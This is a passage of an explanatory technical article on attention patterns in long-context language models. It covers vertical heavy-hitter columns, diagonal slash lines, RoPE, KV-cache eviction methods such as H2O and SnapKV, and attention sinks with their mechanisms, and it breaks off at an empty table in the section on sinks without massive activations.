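# Heavy-hitter tokens and fixed relative offsets in the attention patterns of long-context language models

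## How to read an attention matrix

Language models such as Llama and Qwen are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Attention moves information between tokens. For every token, it assigns a weight to that token and to each token before it, then mixes information from these tokens in proportion to their weights. The weights form a table called the attention matrix, with one row for each token that receives information and one column for each token that supplies it.

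When a model reads a long text, much of the attention weight falls on a few tokens that nearly every later token attends to. These tokens appear as vertical lines in a plot of the matrix. Weight also gathers on tokens a fixed distance back, forming diagonal lines that researchers call slashes. Engineers care about both because a model that computes only the lines can skip most of the attention computation. Other researchers want to know whether the lines help explain what the model does. Almost all the evidence comes from open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) with about 10 billion parameters or fewer, so general claims about language models in this area are based on fairly small models.

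### From tokens to weights

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and the attention formula that most language models still use. The model represents the token at each position as a vector, a list of numbers. Three learned matrices turn this vector into three others, called the query, key and value. The book *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) metaphorically describes the query as the information sought at a position, the key as the information available there, and the value as the information that moves. The model computes the dot product of the query at position i and the key at position j, which is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions.

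That query-key product is the attention logit. With all queries stacked in a matrix Q and all keys in a matrix K, the attention weights are

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where d is the number of components in each query and key. Softmax works on one row at a time. It takes the exponential of every entry and divides by the row's total, so every weight is positive and each row sums to 1. The exponential exaggerates differences: scaled logits of 2 and 0 give weights in a ratio of about 7.4 to 1. Some papers call A[i,j] an attention score. Here it is always the attention weight, the share of attention that position i gives to position j.

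Dividing by √d keeps the logits from growing too large. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the components of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, a typical unscaled logit would be around 8 in size. They suspect that products this large make the softmax gradients tiny, so that learning stalls.

A model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens. The causal mask prevents this by setting every logit with j greater than i to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential turns these logits into zeros, which fill the upper right triangle of the matrix. Row 1 has only one unmasked entry, so that entry's weight is 1 whatever its logit was.

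The output of attention is AV, where V stacks the value vectors. Row i of the output is a weighted average of the value vectors at positions 1 to i. A position with a large weight therefore contributes little to the average if its value vector is close to zero.

A transformer repeats this computation many times. Each layer has several heads, which are attention units that run in parallel with their own learned matrices. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer, each with 64-component queries and keys. The layer joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by another learned matrix. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and the result goes to the next layer. One text therefore produces a separate attention matrix for every head in every layer. In higher layers, column 7 no longer represents only the seventh token, because the vector at position 7 already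 contains information from positions 1 to 6.

Many recent models save memory by letting a group of query heads, called a KV group, share one set of keys and values. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of efficiency methods, notes that this sharing also reduces the data moved through the GPU's memory. Heads in a KV group keep their own queries, so their attention matrices can differ, but in practice they may look much alike. In *VSPrefill*, Chen (2026) found closely similar patterns within KV groups of Qwen3-4B-Instruct and clearly different patterns between groups.

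Inference, the use of a trained model, has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and computes the full triangle of weights. During decoding, it generates tokens one by one, and each new token adds a row to the matrix. To compute that row, the model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which it keeps in the KV cache. The number of weights computed during prefill grows with the square of the prompt's length. Chen timed Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a prompt of 256,000 tokens and found that attention took 57.76 seconds, nearly 90% of the wait before the first generated token.

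### Two lines in a five-token matrix

An invented example shows what the lines look like as numbers. The matrix below belongs to an imaginary head reading five tokens.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1.00 | | | | |
| Row 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | | | |
| Row 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | | |
| Row 4 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | |
| Row 5 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

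Token 1 has a weight of at least 0.40 in every row, so column 1 would be a dark vertical line in a plot with dark cells for high weights. The column's sum is 1.00 + 0.80 + 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 3.00. A token whose column has a large sum like this is a heavy hitter.

The slash line is a little harder to see. The offset Δ is the distance i − j between the attending token and the attended one, so the main diagonal has offset 0 and the diagonal just below it has offset 1. From row 2 onward, each row places at least half its weight on the token just before the attending one. These entries lie at offset 1 and sum to 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 2.30. Adding or averaging the weights along each diagonal is called diagonal aggregation, and it reduces the matrix to one number per offset.

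The five column sums add up to 5, and so do the five diagonal sums, because each set counts every weight once and each of the five rows sums to 1. In a text of n tokens, each set adds up to n.

### What even attention looks like

A large sum need not mean that a head singles anything out. Suppose all the permitted logits in each row are equal. Row i has i entries after masking, so softmax gives each of them a weight of 1/i. Column j begins at row j, and its sum is

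1/j + 1/(j+1) + ... + 1/n

Diagonal Δ begins at row Δ + 1, since a token needs Δ tokens before it, and its sum is

1/(Δ+1) + 1/(Δ+2) + ... + 1/n

Column 1 therefore has the same total as diagonal 0, column 2 the same total as diagonal 1, and so on. For n = 5, these totals fall from 2.28 for column 1 to 0.20 for column 5.

| Column | Offset | Entries | Even-attention sum | Sum divided by entries | Column sum in the example | Diagonal sum in the example |
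|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 2.28 | 0.46 | 3.00 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Early tokens and short offsets look heavy even when a head spreads its attention evenly over the available positions. In the example, offset 0 has the second-largest diagonal sum, 1.40, but even attention would have given 2.28. Row 1 contributes 1.00 of the 1.40 because its token can attend only to itself. In the other rows, the head puts little weight on a token's own position.

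Dividing each sum by its number of entries only partly solves the problem. Early columns and short-offset diagonals include the top rows of the matrix, where each token's attention is divided among few tokens, so their averages stay high. At 6,000 tokens, the even-attention sum for column 1 is more than 55,000 times that for the last column. Dividing by the number of entries reduces the ratio to about 9.

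Published measures differ in whether they divide each sum by its number of entries. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, do, because they score a head at each offset by its average weight along the diagonal. They also leave out every entry that involves positions 1 to 4, because early tokens receive disproportionately large weights. This removes some of the baseline too, lowering the even-attention sum for offset 0 in a 6,000-token text from 9.28 to 7.19. Chen divides all column and diagonal sums by n, which turns each set into shares that add up to 1 but leaves the tilt toward early tokens and short offsets unchanged, because every sum shrinks by the same factor.

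A vertical line also adds to the totals of the diagonals it crosses, and a slash line adds to the totals of the columns it crosses. In the example, offset 4 has no slash line but scores 0.40, twice its even-attention value, because the only entry on its diagonal belongs to the vertical line in column 1. In a long text, a single entry hardly affects most diagonals, but those at the farthest offsets have so few entries that a heavy first column can dominate them.

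Researchers often want to know how much of the attention a chosen set of entries captures. The standard measure is attention recall, the share of the full attention weight that falls on the selected subset S:

R(S) = (1/n) × the sum of A[i,j] over all (i,j) in S

Suppose S consists of column 1 and diagonal 1 in the example. Together they hold 3.00 + 2.30 − 0.80 = 4.50, where the subtraction avoids counting the entry they share twice. Recall is therefore 4.50/5, or 90%, from 8 of the 15 permitted entries. The same 8 entries would reach 61% if each row spread its attention evenly over its permitted entries, so the 90% is less impressive than it sounds.

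### How position enters a logit

A slash line requires the logit to depend on distance, but the product of a query and a key does not by itself depend on distance. If the vectors at two positions are identical, their keys are identical too, however far apart they are. To supply this dependence, Vaswani and colleagues added a position-dependent vector of sines and cosines to each token's vector at the network's input. Most current models instead use rotary position embedding, or RoPE. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls it the most common method both for ordinary multi-head attention and for models with KV groups.

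RoPE turns each query and each key by an angle proportional to its position. In two dimensions, a turn by an angle φ is multiplication by the matrix

R(φ) = [ cos φ, −sin φ ; sin φ, cos φ ]

with the semicolon separating the rows. Let θ be the angle per position. The model turns the query at position i by iθ and the key at position j by jθ, and then takes their dot product:

(R(iθ)qᵢ)ᵀ(R(jθ)kⱼ) = qᵢᵀ R((j − i)θ) kⱼ

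Transposing a rotation reverses it, so the query's and key's rotations combine into a single rotation by the difference between their angles. This difference depends only on the distance between their positions. In a 2021 blog post, *rotary embeddings*, the research group EleutherAI explains geometrically that moving the query and key along the text by the same amount rotates both equally, so the angle between them, and therefore their dot product, stays the same.

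Suppose θ = 30° per position and the query and key are both the vector (1, 0) before rotation. At positions 5 and 3, the model rotates them by 150° and 90°, so they end up 60° apart and their dot product is 0.5. At positions 105 and 103, the rotations are 3,150° and 3,090°, so the difference and the dot product are the same as before. The dot product would be 1 at offset 0 and again at offset 12, where the difference is a full circle.

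Real queries and keys have more than two components, so RoPE splits them into d/2 pairs and turns each pair at its own speed. The speeds follow θ_ℓ = b^(−2ℓ/d), with ℓ running from 0 to d/2 − 1 and a base b that is classically 10,000. For d = 128 there are 64 pairs. The fastest completes a circle in just over 6 positions, the slowest in about 54,000. The logit is then

qᵢᵀ R(Δ) kⱼ

where R(Δ) now stands for the whole set of rotations, each pair turned back by Δ times its own angle. The rotation depends on the offset alone, while qᵢ and kⱼ still carry the content of the tokens. When the pairs' contributions line up at some offset, the logits there can peak and produce a slash line.

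### Why published pictures show samples, averages or sums

A full attention matrix for a long text is too large to store. At 128,000 tokens, one head's matrix has about 16.4 billion entries, which take up roughly 33 gigabytes at two bytes each. An A100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, which has to hold the model and the matrices for all its heads.

Most software therefore never writes the matrix out. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) observed in *FlashAttention* that standard attention code spends much of its time moving the matrix between the GPU's large, slower memory and its small, fast memory. They wrote a fused kernel, a single GPU routine that performs all the steps of attention. It loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values into fast memory, computes the logits for that block, and adds the block's contribution to the output. Softmax needs the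 total of the whole row, so FlashAttention tracks each row's largest logit and total so far, and rescales the partial output whenever a new block changes them.

After the last block, the output is exactly AV, and the attention weights have been discarded. The number of query-key products still grows with the square of the length, but the extra memory grows only linearly. Dao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 medium with 1,024 tokens, counting both the forward pass and the backward pass used in training. Memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

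Anyone who wants to look at the attention weights has to compute them separately. They can run slower code on shorter texts, or compute the rows for a sample of queries. Chen modified the kernel to add up columns and diagonals block by block and keep only the totals. Cheng and colleagues published pictures of attention matrices from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each averaged over many prompts from LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks.

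These choices affect which lines are visible. Averaging over prompts preserves slash lines, because a given offset falls on the same diagonal in every matrix, and a heavy first column, because its position is also fixed. A heavy hitter at position 812 in one prompt and position 3,040 in another mostly disappears from the average. Summing along a diagonal discards where on the diagonal the weight fell. A total of 50 can come from 100 tokens that each give half their attention to one offset, or from 5,000 tokens that each give it 1%.

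## H2O: tokens that accumulate attention across a text

In *H2O*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) used "heavy hitter", an existing computer science term for very frequent items in a data stream, for tokens that collect a lot of attention. They wanted to shrink the KV cache. By their calculation, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 180 gigabytes of cache to handle 128 texts of 1,024 tokens at once. The parameters themselves take up about a third of that at two bytes each. Their method, the Heavy-Hitter Oracle (H2O), caps the cache at a fixed size. When the cache is full, H2O evicts a token that has collected little attention so far, which means deleting its keys and values so that no later token can attend to it.

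The idea came from measurements that Zhang and colleagues made by running OPT, a family of open-weight models from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They counted an attention weight as negligible if it was below 1% of the largest weight in its row. In almost every layer, more than 95% of the weights were negligible. The column sums, the total attention each token received, roughly followed a power law, with a few very large totals and a long tail of small ones. When they masked the heavy hitters, accuracy fell drastically. That drop is hard to interpret, because many heavy hitters were at the beginning of sentences, and removing a text's first token can disrupt a model whatever the token means.

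The H2O paper also plots each word's accumulated attention against how often it co-occurs with other words in the data, and reports a high correlation. Common words have more chances to co-occur with others and to collect attention, so frequency alone may explain much of the correlation.

### The eviction rule on a cache of four tokens

H2O scores a token by the part of its column that exists so far. At step t, the score of token j is

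s_j(t) = A[j,j] + A[j+1,j] + ... + A[t,j]

Half the cache holds the tokens with the highest scores, and the other half holds the most recent tokens, whatever their scores. H2O computes scores and selects tokens separately for each head, so a token can be kept in one head's cache and evicted from another's. After prefill, H2O fills both halves with tokens from the prompt. Each generated token then adds a row of attention weights to the scores and causes one eviction.

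The five-token matrix from the previous section can serve as an example. Suppose the cache has room for four tokens, two heavy hitters and two recent ones. The first four tokens fill it, and the fifth forces the first eviction.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total after row 4 | 2.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.05 | | |
| Row 5 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.05 | |
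| Total after row 5 | 3.00 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.05 | |
| Row 6 | 0.50 | 0.05 | evicted | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Total after row 6 | 3.50 | 0.82 | evicted | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

After row 5, H2O keeps tokens 4 and 5 because they are recent. It has two places left for tokens 1, 2 and 3, so it drops token 3, which has the lowest total.

Suppose token 6 would have given token 3 a weight of 0.20. With token 3 gone, softmax spreads that 0.20 over the remaining tokens in proportion to their weights, which multiplies each weight by 1.25. Token 1 rises from 0.40 to 0.50. *MomentKV* (2026) points out that eviction methods with quite different scores all rescale the weights in this way. After row 6, tokens 5 and 6 are the recent ones. Whether token 4 is kept now depends on its total attention, which is the lowest at 0.60.

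Token 2 survives both rounds, although it received only 0.07 in attention from the last two rows while token 4 received 0.55. Most of token 2's total comes from rows 2 and 3.

The rule selects tokens without information about which ones later text will need. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a version that also counted attention from future tokens, and found the two equally effective. They also proved that if adding a token to a larger cache never helps more than adding it to a smaller one, the greedy choice reaches about 63% of the best possible score, reduced by two error terms. This guarantee applies to the attention-based score, so it does not bound the loss in text quality.

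### What H2O achieved in 2023

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT, LLaMA and GPT-NeoX models with 6.7 to 175 billion parameters on eight tasks, including multiple-choice questions and summarization. They varied the cache from 4% to 100% of its full size. For OPT-30B with a 20% cache, they also tested the two halves of the method separately. The table gives accuracy in percent and the score expected from random guessing.

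| Task | Guessing | Full cache | Recent tokens only | Heavy hitters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA | 50 | 78.51 | 55.82 | 67.25 | 78.45 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 43.20 | 25.20 | 26.60 | 43.00 |
| MathQA | 20 | 26.23 | 20.87 | 21.98 | 26.87 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 70.24 | 49.17 | 47.36 | 69.06 |

Keeping both heavy hitters and recent tokens nearly matches the full cache. Heavy hitters alone score close to chance on three of the four tasks, and on Winogrande they do worse than recent tokens alone. The tokens with the highest accumulated attention were therefore not always enough for the model to do the task.

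These tasks also made it easy to discard most of the cache, because each question came after five solved examples that did little to improve accuracy. In one comparison on PiQA, a model with a full cache scored 80.09% with five examples and 78.89% with none, while H2O with a 20% cache scored 79.22%. With one example or none, the prompts were only 100 to 300 tokens long, and some tasks needed a cache of 30% to 40%.

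The scores are now mainly of historical interest. OPT was trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens, and the speed gains, up to 29 times the output per second, are relative to two serving systems as they were in 2023.

### Why older tokens have larger totals

In the example, token 2 was kept over token 3 partly because it was older. After row 5, token 2 had received an average attention of 0.19 over four queries and token 3 had received 0.21 over three, so ranking by average would have evicted token 2 instead.

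Age raises a total for the same two reasons that tilt the column sums under even attention: older tokens collect weight from more queries, and the earliest queries divide their attention among few tokens. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AhaKV*, derived this tilt for queries and keys with independent random components. On average, such a head attends evenly, so the expected totals satisfy

E[s_{j+1}] − E[s_j] = −1/j

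so each token's expected total is lower than its predecessor's, even though no token matters more than any other.

H2O's scores can show a similar decline in real attention heads. In one LLaMA 2 head processing a 3,600-token text, Gu and colleagues found that the scores fell with position and that H2O evicted a disproportionate share of the tokens after position 1,500, which made up more than half of the text.

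Zhang and colleagues had noticed the bias. In an appendix, they report that replacing totals with averages made performance worse, but they do not explain why. One possible reason is that a new token's average comes from a few queries by its immediate neighbours, which may attend to it just because it is close. Averaging also leaves the second cause of the bias in place, since weights from short rows are still larger.

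*Evict3R* (2025), a method for vision models that process a stream of images, corrects for both causes. It adjusts the weights for row length and divides each token's total by the time the token has spent in the cache. If the adjustment multiplies each weight by the number of tokens in its row, uniform attention gives every token a score of 1. After row 5 of the example, this calculation gives token 2 a score of 0.55 and token 3 a score of 0.82.

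### Scores from recent queries and from values

Language-model researchers have mostly used a simpler method and ignored old queries. *SnapKV* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compresses the prompt once, at the end of prefill. It uses the last few queries of the prompt as an observation window, sums the weights they give to each earlier position, and keeps the window and the highest-scoring positions in each head. All candidates receive weights from the same queries, so older positions no longer have more terms in their sums. With rows 4 and 5 as the window, token 2 in the example scores 0.07 and token 3 scores 0.53.

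Such a window is useful only if its queries attend to the tokens the model will need for its answer. Li and colleagues tested this on conversations with prompts of more than 3,000 tokens and responses of more than 512. The positions that received high attention from the last 128 prompt tokens overlapped strongly with those that received it during generation, and the overlap persisted through four successive stretches of 128 generated tokens.

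Li and colleagues then gave Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 the same documents with different instructions, and the important positions changed. A token can thus be a heavy hitter for one question and unimportant for another, a difference that total attention over all past queries tends to obscure. *Compactor* (2025) accordingly describes the window as especially effective when it contains the question, although Li and colleagues found that the window predicted the important positions well even when the question came before the document.

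SnapKV also pools scores across neighbouring positions before selecting which ones to keep. Li and colleagues warn that without pooling, a model might keep the country code of a phone number and invent the remaining digits. They tested the complete method on a 7-billion-parameter model that had to find one sentence in a document of up to 380,000 tokens, with 1,024 prompt positions in the cache. The model found the sentence reliably up to 140,000 tokens and slightly less often beyond that.

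None of these scores takes account of the value vectors, although a head's output is a weighted average of values. Gu and colleagues sum the weights from recent rows and multiply each total by the squared length of the token's value vector, smoothed over its neighbours. *CAOTE* (2025) measures the damage directly. Let x be the head's output for the current query, and let token j have weight a and value vector v_j. Evicting the token and rescaling the others changes the output by

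a/(1 − a) × (x − v_j)

Evicting a heavy token does not change the output at that step if the token's value vector equals the current output. For a given distance between the two vectors, the change grows steeply as the token's attention weight approaches 1. The formula covers one query in one head, so it does not account for later queries.

### Comparisons on long reasoning traces

When models reason step by step, their output is longer than the prompt, the reverse of the earlier tests. A 200-token question may lead to more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning, so most of the cache holds the model's own text.

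In *Hold Onto That Thought*, Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025) compared eviction methods on eight reasoning benchmarks. They adapted SnapKV to long outputs by moving its window along the generated text. With a full cache, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 70% of grade-school maths problems. With room for only 128 tokens, it solved 37% using H2O, 72% using the adapted SnapKV, and 6% using StreamingLLM, which keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. With 512 tokens, it solved 61% using H2O, 72% using SnapKV and 56% using StreamingLLM. Attention-based selection clearly helped here, and selecting tokens by the attention they received from a window of recent queries worked better than using a running total of attention.

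The traces in this test were short, however. Liu and colleagues stopped every output at 2,048 tokens. On a harder set of maths problems, the same model averaged 1,727 tokens with a full cache, so many answers probably ran into the limit.

A later comparison, which allowed up to 32,768 tokens, had very different results. In *Random Attention*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen3 models and Phi-4-reasoning, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their method keeps the whole prompt and evicts other tokens at random, separately for each KV group. In the main results, which cover three of the four models, it did significantly better than a method that scores tokens in 31 of 60 comparisons and significantly worse in one.

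They then protected the prompt in the same way for every method. The table shows percent accuracy for Qwen3-4B on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, and for Phi-4-reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. R-KV is a version of SnapKV that also penalizes keys similar to others in the cache.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, score alone | Qwen3-4B, prompt kept | Phi-4, score alone | Phi-4, prompt kept |
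|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 70.3 | 82.9 | 44.2 | 66.7 |
| R-KV | 81.0 | 81.2 | 63.6 | 65.5 |
| Recent tokens | 24.6 | 84.3 | 32.3 | 65.8 |
| Random | 45.9 | 87.4 | 43.4 | 67.8 |

With a full cache, the models scored 93.9% and 70.7%. Much of SnapKV's deficit came from losing the question. SnapKV scores tokens using a window of recent reasoning, which retained less of the prompt than any other scoring method did, and nothing in the trace could fully replace the missing text. Random eviction without protection also lost the question and failed badly. The reasoning withstood random cuts because the model kept restating the results it was still using.

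This finding also weakens the earlier case for heavy hitters. StreamingLLM discards nearly all of the question, so H2O may have beaten it partly because H2O kept the question. The finding does not settle why SnapKV did so well for Liu and colleagues. They used a window of 128 queries, while the usual adaptation to long outputs, as *ForesightKV* (2026) describes it, uses 8. Budgets, models and output limits also differed. Wang and colleagues did not run H2O. Its bias toward old tokens might help on these tasks, since the question comes first, but no result here tests that.

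Random eviction fails when a fact appears once in the text and is needed much later. Wang and colleagues placed a passcode in the text and asked for it 57 rounds of eviction later. Random eviction never recovered it, SnapKV recovered it in 0.4% of trials, and R-KV in 84%. R-KV builds on the same kind of attention score as SnapKV, so its penalty for similar keys probably made the difference. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction via a Unified Information-Theoretic Objective* (2026) explains that several keys pointing in the same direction can all receive high weights, so a cache that selects by attention alone may fill up with near-duplicates. A fact that no query has needed yet will also have received little attention. *AvoKV-E* (2026) therefore makes tokens wait before they become eligible for eviction, in case a later query reads them.

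### What eviction tests can prove

If a model still answers well after eviction, the tokens that stayed were sufficient for that task at that cache size, but many other selections may also be sufficient. On the maths and science tasks, a random selection that included the prompt did as well as the best scored selections, even though a random number does not measure a token's contribution. H2O's success therefore cannot by itself show that a token's attention total measures its contribution. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) name H2O and SnapKV as methods that assume attention tracks causal importance. They found no clear gain when they raised the attention that function words receive.

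A drop in quality shows that the model could not perform as well without the evicted tokens as a group, given what remained, but part of the harm may come from the rescaled weights. A token can also matter without its eviction lowering quality, because the vectors of later tokens may already contain its information and remain in the cache.

Wang and colleagues showed that removing information from one place at a time can be misleading. They planted a fact such as "zq = 4729" in reasoning traces from Qwen3-4B, which has eight KV groups per layer, and controlled which groups kept it. When only one group kept the fact, the model recalled it in at most 3% of trials. For the best two groups, recall was 3% and 1% separately but 60% together. It reached 83% with three groups and 99% with all eight. Deleting the fact from any single group would probably have changed recall little, and keeping it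 in only one would have made that copy look almost useless.

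## Attention sinks: why the first token receives so much attention

StreamingLLM lost most of the question in the tests on reasoning traces, but its designers built it to keep a chatbot producing fluent text through day-long conversations with a small cache. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent tokens, fails as soon as the first few tokens leave the cache. They introduced the term "attention sink" for these first tokens, which receive heavy attention regardless of their meaning.

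### Evicting and replacing the first tokens

Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. In their main test, Llama-2-13B processed a 65,000-token book with a cache that held 1,024 tokens.

| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent | 5,158.07 |
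| First 4 and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

When the first four tokens of a book were replaced with line breaks, the model still gave those positions heavy attention and predicted the text almost as well as with the original words. It needed tokens in the first positions, but which tokens they were made little difference.

Evicting the first tokens does so much damage because softmax rescales the remaining weights, as it does after any eviction. If the first token had a weight of 0.80, the other weights grow fivefold. The head's output grows about as much, because first tokens tend to have small value vectors. When this happens in many heads at once, later layers receive vectors unlike those they received in training.

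The damage varies greatly between models. The next table gives perplexity on 400,000 tokens of books, by the number of initial tokens kept in the cache. The total cache size was 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others.

| Model | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
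| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |

StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens by default, but of the four models tested, only Llama-2-7B needed more than one. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models spread the sink over several tokens when their training texts have no consistent first token. Llama 2's developers put a start marker before each paragraph and then cut the text into chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token. This does not explain why the other three models recovered with a single token, since Xiao and colleagues report that those models also had no consistent first token in training.

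### What softmax and the causal mask contribute

Each row of attention weights must sum to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token has useful information. It can add almost nothing to the current token's representation by putting the weight on a single token with a small value vector. Researchers call this a no-operation, or no-op. Spreading the weight evenly would instead add an average of unrelated value vectors.

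Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) show in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), a marker that many models place before every text. In their example, BOS has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest.

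The sink is usually the first token, partly because the causal mask makes it the only token that every other token can attend to. Later tokens cannot affect its vectors, so if it is always BOS, its key and value in a given head are the same for every prompt. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes the first token's keys as biases, meaning constants that shift a computation. These keys are shorter than those of other tokens, so the first token's large logits come from the small angle between its key and the queries.

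A similar pattern appears without softmax. Mamba is a type of language model that carries information forward in a fixed-size state instead of using attention, so it has no weights that must sum to 1. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) examined coefficients in Falcon-Mamba-7B that play a similar role to attention weights, and found that they concentrated on the first token, especially in later layers. The paper also proved that, in a simplified version of Mamba, the vectors of later tokens almost always converge to the first token's vector or its opposite. Processing text in order may therefore be enough to favour the first token. The comparison with attention is loose, however, because Mamba's coefficients can be negative and differ between the components of a vector.

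### How large activations produce a distinctive key

In many models, the first token's high logit comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few components of a few tokens' vectors. Being visible to every token is not enough by itself to give the first token a high logit. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations arise and lead to a sink.

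In Llama 2 7B, they appear in the feed-forward network of the second layer. This network multiplies two projections of its input together. For the affected components, its output is approximately

λ × (s · h)²

where h is the token's normalized vector, s is a fixed direction and λ is a large constant. Because of the square, a token that lines up twice as well with s gets an output four times as large. The affected components share nearly the same direction s, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions. Each layer adds its output to the token's vector, and the middle layers add far too little to these components to change them much. A layer near the end adds values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel them.

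The first token lines up with s because its attention weight on itself is always 1. Attention therefore applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt, which moves its vector toward s. Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary item in the first position of seven Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. There, 98.4% to 99.9% of the items developed massive activations, depending on the model. The rest were mostly rare characters that training had barely changed. Items rarely developed massive activations in later positions.

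This is broader evidence than the line-break test. Line breaks and full stops are unusual because they can also develop massive activations later in a text. In early layers, these tokens attend mostly to themselves, which makes them resemble a first token.

Normalization then rescales the token's vector to a fixed length before attention. Suppose a vector has 4,096 components, of which two are 2,000 and 1,000 and the rest are about 1 in size. Its length is about 2,237, which normalization reduces to 64. The two large components become 57.2 and 28.6, and the others shrink to about 0.03. Normalization would barely change an ordinary vector whose components are all about 1 in size.

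After the second layer of Llama 2 7B, tokens with massive activations have almost identical directions, and their keys in a given head are nearly the same. Sinks develop in heads whose queries lie closer to this shared key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. In heads whose queries lie closer to the ordinary keys, attention depends more on content.

### The circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2, released in 2019, builds its sink in a slightly different way. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the version with 124 million parameters. Instead of using RoPE, GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's vector at the input. It also adds a constant vector, the query bias b, to every query in a head. If qᵢ is the query before this addition, the logit before scaling is

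(qᵢ + b) · kⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ + b · kⱼ

The term b · kⱼ does not depend on the attending token i, so a large value for one token j raises that token's logit in every row that can attend to it, which produces a vertical line.

The dot product of the query bias and the first token's key becomes large in three steps. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the position vector for position 1 into a signal with a few very large components. Later layers compute keys using matrices that have large entries for exactly those components. The resulting key therefore points in nearly the same direction as the query bias.

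Ran-Milo and colleagues tested these steps by changing the model as it ran. They used 300 excerpts of prose, maths problems and code, each cut to 40 tokens, and measured the average attention weight that tokens 21 to 40 gave to token 1 in layers 4 to 11. If each of these tokens spread its attention evenly, the average would be 0.034.

| Change | Average weight on token 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
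| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Make the same swap with the raw position vectors | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's word vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns for the largest components | 0.367 |
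| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |

Replacing the first word's position vector removes the attention sink, but erasing the word itself changes almost nothing. These two interventions show that later layers respond to the position signal after the feed-forward network has transformed it. Three columns of the key matrix account for about a third of the sink, while three random columns have no measurable effect.

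Without the query bias, token 1 still receives more than seven times its even share of attention, so the circuit explains only part of the sink. The excerpts were also much shorter than the texts long-context models are built to handle.

Many later models have no query bias, and models with RoPE have no learned position vectors, but these models still develop sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce sinks through different circuits. A method that removes the sink from GPT-2 may therefore have no effect in Llama.

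### Sinks without massive activations

Massive activations and sinks usually occur on the same tokens. Sun and colleagues tested whether one requires the other by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. In the table, the sink ratio is the share of heads whose average attention weight on the first token exceeds a threshold.

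| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
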